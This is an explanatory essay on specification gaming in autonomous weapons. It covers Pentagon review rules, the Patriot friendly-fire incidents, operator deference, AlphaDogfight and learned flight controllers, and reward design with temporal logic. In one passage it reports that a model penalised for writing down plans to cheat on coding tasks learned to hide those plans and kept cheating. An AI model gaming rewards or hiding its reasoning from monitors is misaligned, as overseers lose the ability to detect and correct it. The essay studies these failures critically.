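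The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy review a covered weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the first review they check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers produce a preliminary legal review for the first decision and a completed one for the second.

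These officials may never review the interceptor. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, targets only objects, not people, and has an operator who supervises it and can stop an engagement in time. Someone must document that the exemption applies, and the weapon still needs testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

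Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. The requirement is often misread as meaning that a person must approve each shot. A commander could satisfy it by switching the interceptor on for one night over one valley, after considering what is likely to fly there and who lives below.

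There is no formal definition of the appropriate level of human judgment. Tan cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. Militaries can also require more human judgment than the minimum. Tan's example is a drone made by Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack.

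### The order to rewrite the directive

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing. It also orders standardised test methods for AI in national security within 120 days.

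A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited human judgment. He asked about friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemies who might deliberately provoke incidents. He requested answers by 26 June.

The update was due by 3 September, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued it. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest version available, and nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the testing requirements will survive. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons.

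According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, a more recent law requires the Pentagon to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Part of the notice can be classified. The law doesn't give Congress a veto, but an official who has to write down why a weapon skipped its review may think harder about granting the waiver. The exemption for base defence involves no waiver, so the Pentagon would not have to notify the committees about an interceptor exempted that way.

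Some senators want firmer rules on human control. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

International rules are further off. When the 128 parties to the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They agreed instead to start developing rules, under a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. That wording comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.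 More than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention requires consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

The decision changes nothing yet for an engineer or a lawyer assessing the interceptor. The existing law on attacks still applies, and so does Article 36 for the states that accepted it.

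### What each layer can catch

The people around the formula have different opportunities to notice what it leaves out:

| Layer | Omitted case it could catch | How it may depend on the test formula |
|---|---|---|
| Live trials | Debris landing much further away than the simulator predicts | Testers may score the trial with the same formula |
| Legal review | No means of weighing civilian harm against military gain | Lawyers take the weapon's accuracy from the test report |
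| Senior review | A plan to use the weapon over unsurveyed ground | Officials read summaries of the same results |
| Commander | A house built last spring, or a full clinic | The commander trusts the tested failure rate when choosing the area |
| Operator | An intruder that is already falling | The operator's screen shows the classifier's confidence |

The commander is best placed to know about the family in the unmapped house, because soldiers at the base may drive past it every day. The lawyers in the capital will almost certainly never hear about that house, but they can ask what the weapon does wherever the map is out of date.

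A layer of review adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the formula. Suppose a military's new weapons have a total of 100 serious defects and its failure specifications miss 30. If reviewers gather their own facts and find 70 percent of those 30, 9 remain. But if the reviewers have only the test report for 24 of the 30, and it shows a pass, they can investigate only the other 6. At the same rate, they find about 4, and 26 remain.

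Contractors who shape a test to suit their product make this worse, because everyone who later relies on the test sees flattering results. Reviewers can protect themselves by asking for raw recordings rather than scores and by sending someone to inspect the ground. These independent checks take time, and the June memorandum puts the Pentagon under pressure to move faster.

The layers also work only if people use them. In an October 2026 GAO report, officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Outsiders also can't easily check how the senior review performs because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive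 to particular weapons.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Ten days later a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, probably because of a power failure. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they couldn't easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still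 in transit from the United States.

The people in charge of the weapon fired it. The classification met the computer's criteria, everything on their screens supported it, and they had no independent source that might have contradicted it. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force also found that training exercises had already exposed the poor performance of the identification equipment, and nobody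 had fixed it. This last finding most weakens the idea that human layers compensate for a bad specification, because people knew about the problem and fielded the system anyway.

### Deference and speed

Laboratory evidence suggests that people defer to a machine even when it has no information. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire. The robot's answers were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on first answers to about 50 percent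 on final ones.

The participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar and deliberately difficult task, so the figures probably overstate how easily a trained operator would give way. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's experiment, also from 2024, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or a computer. Excessive trust was most common among people who knew a little about AI, while people who knew the least tended to distrust it. Excessive trust levelled off among those who knew the most. This finding supports the directive's requirement that operators learn a weapon's limitations as well as its controls.

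Training can't give operators more time, however. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and comes into view 2.5 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds to judge whether an intruder is hostile and worth the risk can assess three in that time. If ten arrive together, the interceptor engages the other seven after at most a brief look from the operator. The directive also exempts base defences against sudden and massed attacks from senior review, so the weapons that don't get that review are often those whose operators can contribute least.

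The rationale for the exemption is that such weapons shoot at objects in a known place, and a base that waited for approval for each shot might lose many people. Commanders can also exercise judgment in advance by choosing when and where the interceptor may fire. But a decision made hours ahead relies on predicting, mainly from tests, how the weapon will behave.

### Reviews of software that keeps changing

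A legal review applies to the version of the weapon that the reviewers examined. If engineers retrain the interceptor's controller every week, a review from January covers a version that has been replaced by February.

The directive partly addresses this by requiring changed software to be retested, with automated tools wherever feasible, to confirm that the safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could trigger retesting. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Someone has to judge what counts as substantial, and a long series of small updates may never trigger a new review, even if the fiftieth version behaves very differently from the first.

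However, the directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly. That is sensible against an enemy who adapts, but it makes each human review harder to repeat. Automated tests can keep up with weekly versions, and those tests are likely to use the failure specification. The fourth premise therefore comes closer to being true as the software changes more often.

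Reviewers can slow this drift by approving limits that retraining doesn't affect, such as a fixed firing area enforced by separate software. They can also slow it by comparing each new version with the last one they examined in full instead of the version just before it.

### AI developers also use more than a reward

The contrast with ordinary AI systems is smaller than the boat example suggests. Large developers also write down principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, evaluate the models before release and monitor their use afterwards. If a model scores well on its reward but fails an evaluation, the developer can withhold it. The fourth premise is therefore not literally true of these systems either.

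Some of these layers are less independent than they look. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a model compares pairs of answers against the written principles, and the developers use its preferences to build a reward. The principles improve the reward but aren't a separate check on it. Monitoring can lose its independence in the same way. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks learned to hide the plans and often went on cheating. A military that trained its interceptor to satisfy the reviewers' checklist would risk the same result.

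The main differences are in legal force and accountability. A developer can usually rewrite its principles whenever it likes, while a defence ministry can't release itself from the law of armed conflict. Civilian law has begun to reduce these differences. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, though it doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

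A developer's own limits are especially weak when the customer is a government. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon acted against Anthropic because the company had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's measures "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its defences during a war. The directive also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw in a fielded model could not withdraw it unilaterally.

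Accountability in war also has gaps. A commander can face a court martial and a state can owe compensation, which is more than a company risks for most bad outputs. But a disproportionate attack is generally a war crime only if the attacker knew the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who switched on the interceptor after reading a test report that showed no failures may not have known this, so a gap in the failure specification can make prosecution harder as well as making the test less reliable.

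### Whether reviewers make engineers careless

An engineer who knows that lawyers, officials and operators will also look at the interceptor may put less effort into the formula. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security if each relies on the others to stay alert. No comparable evidence exists for people who write failure specifications, so the size of the effect is a guess.

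Suppose that, in the earlier example, engineers who expect a review miss 60 of the 100 defects instead of 30. Reviewers who gather their own facts leave 18 of those 60, twice as many as before but still fewer than the 30 that careful engineers would miss with no review. If the reviewers mostly read test reports, about 52 remain, and the military would have been safer with careful engineers and no reviewers.

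Review can also make engineers more careful if reviewers send back each defect they find and ask why the formula missed it. An operator who sees the interceptor fire at a drone that was already falling has found a case the specification omits, and the engineers can add it to the next version. They can do this only if someone records the incident as a failure even though the software logged it as a pass.

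## Weapon controllers trained in simulation

When an operator reports a bad shot that the software logged as a pass, the engineers can improve the formula. A training program that gets only the software's log counts the shot as a success and makes similar shots more common.

The comparison with the racing boat holds when a team trains a weapon's controller on a reward function, because optimisation pushes the controller to exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Until training ends, the reward function alone determines which behaviour is kept. Much of the published work on such controllers concerns air combat.

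### How a combat controller learns

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source environment for training controllers to fight beyond visual range with radar and missiles. It simulates the behavior of each aircraft, missile and radar. On a desktop processor, it runs a one-on-one fight about 104 times faster than real time, so one copy can simulate more than three months of combat in a day.

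In the standard set-up, the controller makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, based on a table describing its own aircraft, the other aircraft and any missiles. It chooses how much to change heading (up to 45 degrees), altitude (up to 80 metres) and speed (up to 80 metres per second), and whether to fire. Conventional flight software turns the first three choices into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. If the controller chooses to fire, the simulator picks the target and the missile.

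The reward is a weighted sum of separate terms:

reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + w₃ × r₃ + …

Some reward terms cover position, such as closing with an opponent, tracking it, or having an altitude or speed advantage. Others cover missile launches, duplicate launches, hits and evasion. The rest cover survival and the final win or loss. A researcher can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. None of the terms concerns people on the ground. The table also gives the controller each aircraft's side, so it never has to work out whether a track is hostile.

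At first the controller acts more or less at random, and training then makes its higher-scoring choices more frequent.

The weights of the reward terms matter as much as the terms themselves. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 0.01 for every step survived, 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, and stops each fight after 1,000 steps. A controller that attacks wins 80 percent of its fights and loses the rest, and its fights last 500 steps on average. It receives an average of 5 for survival and 3 for the result, a total of 8. A controller that flies away and never gets caught receives 10. Each term looks reasonable by itself, but with these weights, training favors fleeing over attacking. Sun and Tan's software can display each term separately, which would help a designer notice this.

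The controller also needs opponents to train against. Sun and Tan supply scripted ones, from aircraft that fly straight ahead to aggressive attackers, and also support self-play. Greco (2026), in a thesis on simulated dogfights, had the learner fight frozen copies of itself, so that the opponent stayed the same while the learner adapted to it. Scripted opponents are simpler but riskier. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, warn that their controller may work only against predictable enemies because the opponents it trained against didn't adapt.

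The last step is to move the controller to hardware. Developers can prepare by varying the simulator's settings during training, so that the controller can't depend on any one of them. They can also run it on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data. Even a move between simulated aircraft can be hard. Sun and Tan trained a controller on the F-16 alone and tried it on four other types. It won 45.5 percent of its fights on average, even after they had adapted the flight software to each aircraft.

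### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known contest between such controllers took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had eight teams build programs that flew simulated F-16s in close combat. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, also beat a human F-16 instructor five fights to none. According to *AI Versus Ace*, a news report on the contest, Heron's program had trained on 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat. Those figures would make each dogfight last a tenth of a second, so the 4 billion were probably simulation steps.

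Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. Nobody fired simulated bullets in the contest. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

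An opponent lost one unit of health per second when it was 500 feet away and 0.4 when it was 2,000 feet away. An aircraft also lost the fight if it dropped below 1,000 feet.

An untrained program almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it would learn very little from this score alone. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success. They rewarded the program for pointing at the opponent, getting behind it and closing in from there, and penalised it for being in the opponent's sights. Another penalty, for flying low, was −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at the 1,000-foot limit.

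They trained three controllers with different versions of this reward, some for up to a month. A fourth network chose among the three ten times a second. It trained against itself and 30 other opponents, starting with easy scripted ones and later facing the ones that were hardest for it to beat more often. The finished program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

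It did so partly by shooting head-on. Two of the three controllers had no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every direction. American pilots are not allowed to practise head-on gun attacks on each other because of the risk of collision. But in the contest, as Pope and colleagues describe it, an aircraft could lose only through gun damage or by flying too low, so a near-collision carried no penalty. The program also received the opponent's position and orientation without sensor noise, which made aiming much easier than it would be in a real aircraft.

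The head-on attack was a legitimate way to win the contest, and Lockheed Martin's team wanted to win. It looks more like specification gaming when judged as preparation for real combat, because it satisfies the scoring rule while ignoring a danger that pilots of these aircraft take very seriously.

### Learned controllers on real aircraft

Since 2020, programs of this kind have flown real fighters. In September 2023, an AI program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. A pilot sat in the X-62A's cockpit as a failsafe (TWZ, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). The following spring, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 as the AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour, chasing a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024).

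The clearest case of reinforcement learning in flight is Centaur, a program that the German company Helsing (2025) trained by self-play. It first flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic on 28 May 2025. By its third flight, on 3 June, it was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D at long range. In some tests, the testers switched off command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. The weapons were simulated, and Centaur only signalled to the pilot when to fire. The head of Saab's Gripen business told TWZ that the pilot remained in command of the aircraft.

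Centaur has since beaten human pilots several times in simulated combat, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). Helsing plans the first flight of its own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, for 2027.

In April 2026 AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes both programmes for the Air Force and mentions no weapon release. It also gives no details of how the agents were built, so they may not have been learned controllers.

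DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors, and the pilot can switch back to manual control at any time.

In 2026 the US Air Force also began live-fire tests of "collaborative combat aircraft", drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets. The first test used Anduril's YFQ-44A (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Another of these drones, the YFQ-42A, recently fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Neither test shows that a learned controller decided to shoot, because a person can order the launch and software with hand-written rules can fly the aircraft.

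Learned controllers have flown real fighters in mock combat, but as of early December 2026 none is publicly known to control the release of live weapons. In the flights whose details are public, people still decide whether to fire, a decision that Sun and Tan's controllers make themselves in the simulator. A controller that had learned bad firing habits could still pass them on to a pilot who follows its cues.

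### Gamed rewards, simulator errors and failed transfers

A trained controller can disappoint its designers for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

A controller trained in simulation may have exploited its reward. An interceptor that fires over unmapped ground because its reward formula omits unmapped houses does the same in the real world as in the simulator, and the formula gives it a high score in both.

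The controller may have exploited an error in the simulator. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor. Suppose the interceptor's simulator stops tracking debris after ten seconds. A controller could learn to hit intruders at great height, so that the debris is still falling when tracking stops and is never recorded as landing near a building. The reward correctly penalises debris near mapped buildings, but the simulator doesn't model all the debris. In a flight trial, that debris would land and the violations would appear.

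A controller may also fail to transfer without having exploited anything. Pope and colleagues found that their program sometimes won a fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the identical fight on another. The same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth, and with 50 decisions per simulated second, these differences grew until they changed the result. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, without changing the reward.

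| Fault | Score in the simulator | Score in flight on the same formula | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the reward | High | High | A person or another formula checks what the reward leaves out |
| Exploits a simulator error | High | Low where the simulator is wrong | Flights, or a second simulator with different errors |
| Fails to transfer | High | Low, often in scattered situations | Flights, or tests on the real hardware |

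Flight trials won't expose an exploited reward if testers score them with the training formula, because the score stays high. Exploited simulator errors and ordinary transfer failures are hard to tell apart because both make performance worse in flight than in the simulator.

Engineers can separate them by comparing the finished controller with earlier versions. Suppose an early version intercepts above the height where the simulator loses track of debris in 5 percent of engagements. If the finished controller does so in 40 percent, training probably caused the increase. If the share is still 5 percent, the simulator's error is real but the controller hasn't learned to exploit it. This comparison isn't conclusive, because high intercepts might also have a real advantage, such as leaving time for a second shot. The engineers can check by correcting the debris model and retraining the controller.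 If the high intercepts disappear, the error was causing them.

Dantas and colleagues limit all three faults by restricting what the controller can do. They replaced only the part of a hand-written program that manoeuvres against an opponent, and left the rules for avoiding collisions and returning to base unchanged. This makes the system easier to inspect. However, they haven't tested it on real hardware, and their simulated fights take place at a constant altitude.

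### The interceptor's formula as a reward

Suppose a team uses the interceptor's failure specification directly as the controller's reward. The specification allows a shot only if c is at least 0.9 and d is at least 50.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, give a method for turning formulas into rewards. Each run earns its robustness. For a requirement of the form "if A, then B", their rule is:

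robustness = the larger of −(robustness of A) and (robustness of B)

Let A, the decision to fire, have a robustness of 1 when the interceptor fires and −1 when it holds fire. B is the pair of conditions on the shot, and its scaled margin can't exceed 1. The shot with c = 0.95 and d = 62 had a margin of 0.24, so:

moment when it fires: the larger of −1 and 0.24, which is 0.24

moment when it holds fire: the larger of 1 and B's margin, which is 1

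The reward for the run is the lowest of these values. If the interceptor never fires, the run gets 1, the highest possible reward, while a run with this shot gets 0.24. Firing can match the reward for holding fire only if the classifier's confidence is 100% and the debris lands at least 100 metres from any mapped building. Training will therefore teach the interceptor to let hostile drones through.

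The team could instead give 0 to runs without a shot. Then every shot the formula allows scores higher than holding fire, and the interceptor learns to shoot whenever it is allowed to, even at a drone that is already falling into an empty field. Any value they choose for holding fire reflects a judgment about when a shot is worth taking, which the original formula left out.

A more natural fix, adding a bonus for each interception, raised the harm rate from 2 to 6 percent in the earlier example. Shots over unmapped ground hit more often, so the bonus favours them.

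### How much risk a reward accepts

The size of the bonus and the penalty also determines how many violations the controller will accept in exchange for more interceptions. Suppose the interceptor earns 1 for each interception and loses 10 for each violation of its formula. A new tactic would raise the hit rate from 80 to 95 percent:

gain in reward per engagement: 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

extra violations that cancel the gain: 0.15 / 10 = 0.015

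The controller will therefore adopt the tactic if doing so raises the violation rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. Over 1,000 engagements, that allows up to 15 more violations in exchange for 150 more interceptions. The team may not have intended this exchange rate, but it follows from weighting an interception at 1 and a violation at 10.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a general form of this check. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare a safe default with a gamble that can end well or badly, then calculate the probability of success, p, at which the reward makes the two equally attractive. For the interceptor, the default is to hold fire, with a reward of 0. If a shot ends either in a clean interception or in a violation that earns no bonus:

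0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10)

p = 10/11, or about 0.91

Firing earns more reward on average than holding fire as long as fewer than 1 in 11 shots violate the formula. A commander can judge that rate without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, and most would probably reject it.

Raising the penalty seems the obvious answer, but it creates a problem early in training. Suppose a beginner intercepts the intruder in 80 percent of engagements and violates the formula in 5 percent:

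| Penalty per violation | Extra violations accepted for the new tactic | Beginner's average reward if it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 percentage points | +0.3 |
| 100 | 0.15 percentage points | −4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 percentage points | −49.2 |

Holding fire earns 0, so with a penalty of 100 or more, the beginner controller does better by never firing, and it may stop firing before it has learned to shoot well. Knox and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with cars that learn not to move. They suggest starting from a competent controller, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the controller improves.

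No penalty of any size protects the unmapped house, because the formula records no violation there.

### Eight checks on 19 driving papers

The risk calculation is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The others ask whether a reward:

- includes hints about how to behave, as reward shaping does;
- ranks outcomes differently from the way people would;
- has loopholes that a controller could learn;
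- omits something that matters;
- counts the same thing twice;
- came from trial and error;
- is part of an incompletely described problem.

The checks were applied to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and 13 of the papers clearly used reward shaping. In some, for example, the car earned reward for staying near the centre of its lane, which is usually good driving but not when a pedestrian steps into the lane.

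Knox and colleagues could calculate the reward for particular cases in nine of the papers. Seven of the nine reward functions scored a car that crashed halfway to its destination higher than one that stayed parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Most of the reward functions failed the checks for shaping, ranking and risk. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes matter less, and the rest were research projects, not cars on sale.

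The problem persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car facing an obstacle may still earn a higher reward by hitting it than by waiting, if the penalties for lost time add up to more than the penalty for a crash. They also criticise rewards that give the same penalty for a slow bump and for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The interceptor's reward has this fault, since the penalty for a violation is 10 whether the debris hits an empty shed or a full clinic.

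Knox and colleagues also saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, which counts against the worry. They think this is because designers tune rewards by trial and error, watching what the car does and changing the reward until they are satisfied. All eight teams that described their process worked this way. Pope and colleagues did something similar, with a former pilot and an Air Force officer watching recorded fights. This kind of tuning would probably catch an interceptor that never fired, but it would not catch the danger to a house missing from both the drone's map and the simulator, because nobody watching the simulation could see that anything was wrong.

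Reward shaping can also be worth its risks. Pope and colleagues tried a version of their program whose selecting network was rewarded only for having the opponent in its sights and staying out of the opponent's. In 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two later versions had the same three kinds of controller but added penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low. They won 119 and 126 more fights than they lost. The mix of starting positions differed slightly, so the penalties may not explain the whole improvement.

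Knox and colleagues recommend using forms of shaping that have been proven not to change which behaviour is best. They also want designers to write the true reward separately from the shaping, so that a reader can see which parts describe the goal and which only help the controller learn.

### Rewards written in temporal logic

Li and colleagues proposed temporal logic partly to prevent reward hacking. Their example is a robot that gets a reward whenever it cleans up a mess, and so learns to make messes first. They argue that such rewards poorly describe tasks with several steps and conditions. A formula can require the robot to reach a goal, stay there and avoid every obstacle on the way, and a program can then turn the formula into a reward.

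This does close some loopholes. A formula requiring the racing boat to finish the course would have given no credit for circling in the lagoon. In simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained with Li and colleagues' method learned faster and ended with higher robustness than policies trained on hand-written rewards. But their method also trained the policies on robustness, so the comparison favoured it.

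Robustness has a further drawback as a reward. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a controller with high average robustness may still violate its formula often. Suppose controller A satisfies the formula in 60 percent of runs with a robustness of 1 and violates it in the other 40 percent with a robustness of −0.1. Controller B always satisfies it, with a robustness of 0.3:

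A's average: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56

B's average: 0.3

Training on average robustness would choose A, which breaks the rule in two runs out of five.

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore reward the probability of satisfying the formula. They translate the formula into a reward machine, a program that tracks which parts of a task the controller has completed and gives rewards accordingly. They show that a controller that receives the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulated experiments, controllers trained this way also satisfied the formula more often than controllers trained on robustness.

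The guarantee covers the formula, not the designers' reasons for writing it. Even with an added requirement to stop hostile drones, an interceptor can be correctly proven to satisfy the formula with probability 1 and still drop debris on unmapped houses.

Temporal logic is still useful for the parts of a weapon's task that engineers can state fully, such as staying inside a fixed area. Lawyers and commanders can also read a rule in this form more easily than a list of weights. For example, someone who reads "fire only if the nearest mapped building is at least 50 metres away" can ask about buildings that aren't on the map.

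### One formula for training and testing

If a team uses the same formula as both the reward and the failure specification, it can't find out from the test what is wrong with the reward. A team that has written a good formula will be tempted to do this because it saves work.

Take the interceptor again and divide its bad shots into those the formula registers and those it doesn't. Suppose that before training, 3 percent of engagements involve a registered violation and another 2 percent cause harm that the formula misses. Training penalises the registered violations and cuts them to 0.1 percent. Meanwhile, shots over unmapped ground become more common and the missed harm rises to 6 percent:

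| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the formula registers | 3% | 0.1% |
| Harm the formula misses | 2% | 6% |
| Total | 5% | 6.1% |
| Failure rate in the test | 3% | 0.1% |

The test shows a thirtyfold improvement even though the weapon has become more dangerous. A falsification program would be just as misleading, because it searches for registered violations and training has removed nearly all of them.

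The AlphaDogfight result has the same limitation. Pope and colleagues deliberately made the selecting network's reward resemble the contest's damage score, which was sensible because they wanted to win. The 5–0 victory shows that the program was very good at earning that score, but not whether head-on attacks are wise when a collision would destroy both aircraft, since neither the training nor the contest counted collisions.

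Knox and colleagues seem to advise the opposite. They recommend that the true reward match the main measure used to evaluate the controller, where possible. In most of the driving papers with shaped rewards that they examined closely, the researchers trained on one measure and reported others, so nobody could tell whether a bad result came from weak learning or a bad reward.

A weapon team needs a second score in addition to the training score. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) separates formulas that trigger rewards during training from formulas used to evaluate complete runs afterwards. The reason is technical, since a formula about a whole run gives little guidance partway through it. A weapon team could use the same division for safety, provided that the evaluation formulas have different gaps from the training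 formulas and nobody tunes the controller to satisfy them. If the controller scores badly on the training formula, the learning has failed. If it scores well there but badly on the evaluation formulas, the team should look for a fault in the reward or the simulator.

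## When specification gaming is a real concern: a test applied to six cases

Checking a controller against a second set of formulas takes time, and no team can do it for every component of every weapon. Four questions help engineers decide which systems are likely to game their specifications:

- **(a)** Does anything train, generate or select the system's behaviour by its score on the formula?
- **(b)** Does that process have enough freedom to reach the omitted cases?
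- **(c)** Do those cases occur in real use?
- **(d)** Would the behaviour escape every check that is independent of the formula?

If the answers to (a), (b) and (c) are all yes, the system can game its specification in service. Whether this is dangerous depends on (d). If someone notices the gaming in time, the military can reject the weapon or have it retrained. Otherwise, the weapon repeats the behaviour in every engagement that allows it.

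### What goes wrong without each question

An anti-tank mine with a pressure fuse explodes under any heavy enough vehicle, including a bus. Its rule does not account for who is inside, buses do use mined roads, and nobody checks each vehicle before the mine goes off. Without condition (a), the mine would look like a dangerous case of gaming. But no process selected the mine for blowing up buses, so a better training method or a less exploitable score would not help.

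Question (b) concerns what the process can do. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down. An arm that could lift the block but not tip it couldn't take this shortcut, and the same reward might well teach it to stack. Without (b), engineers would reject both arms. The process must also be rewarded for the omitted case, as the racing boat was in the lagoon.

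For (c), suppose a navy puts the trained interceptor, which has learned to fire over unmapped ground, on a ship in mid-ocean. The drone's map is blank in every direction, but nobody lives there, so this behaviour harms no one. It becomes dangerous again when the ship enters a harbour. Engineers therefore have to answer (c) separately for each place the military uses the weapon, and allow for enemies who deliberately create the omitted cases.

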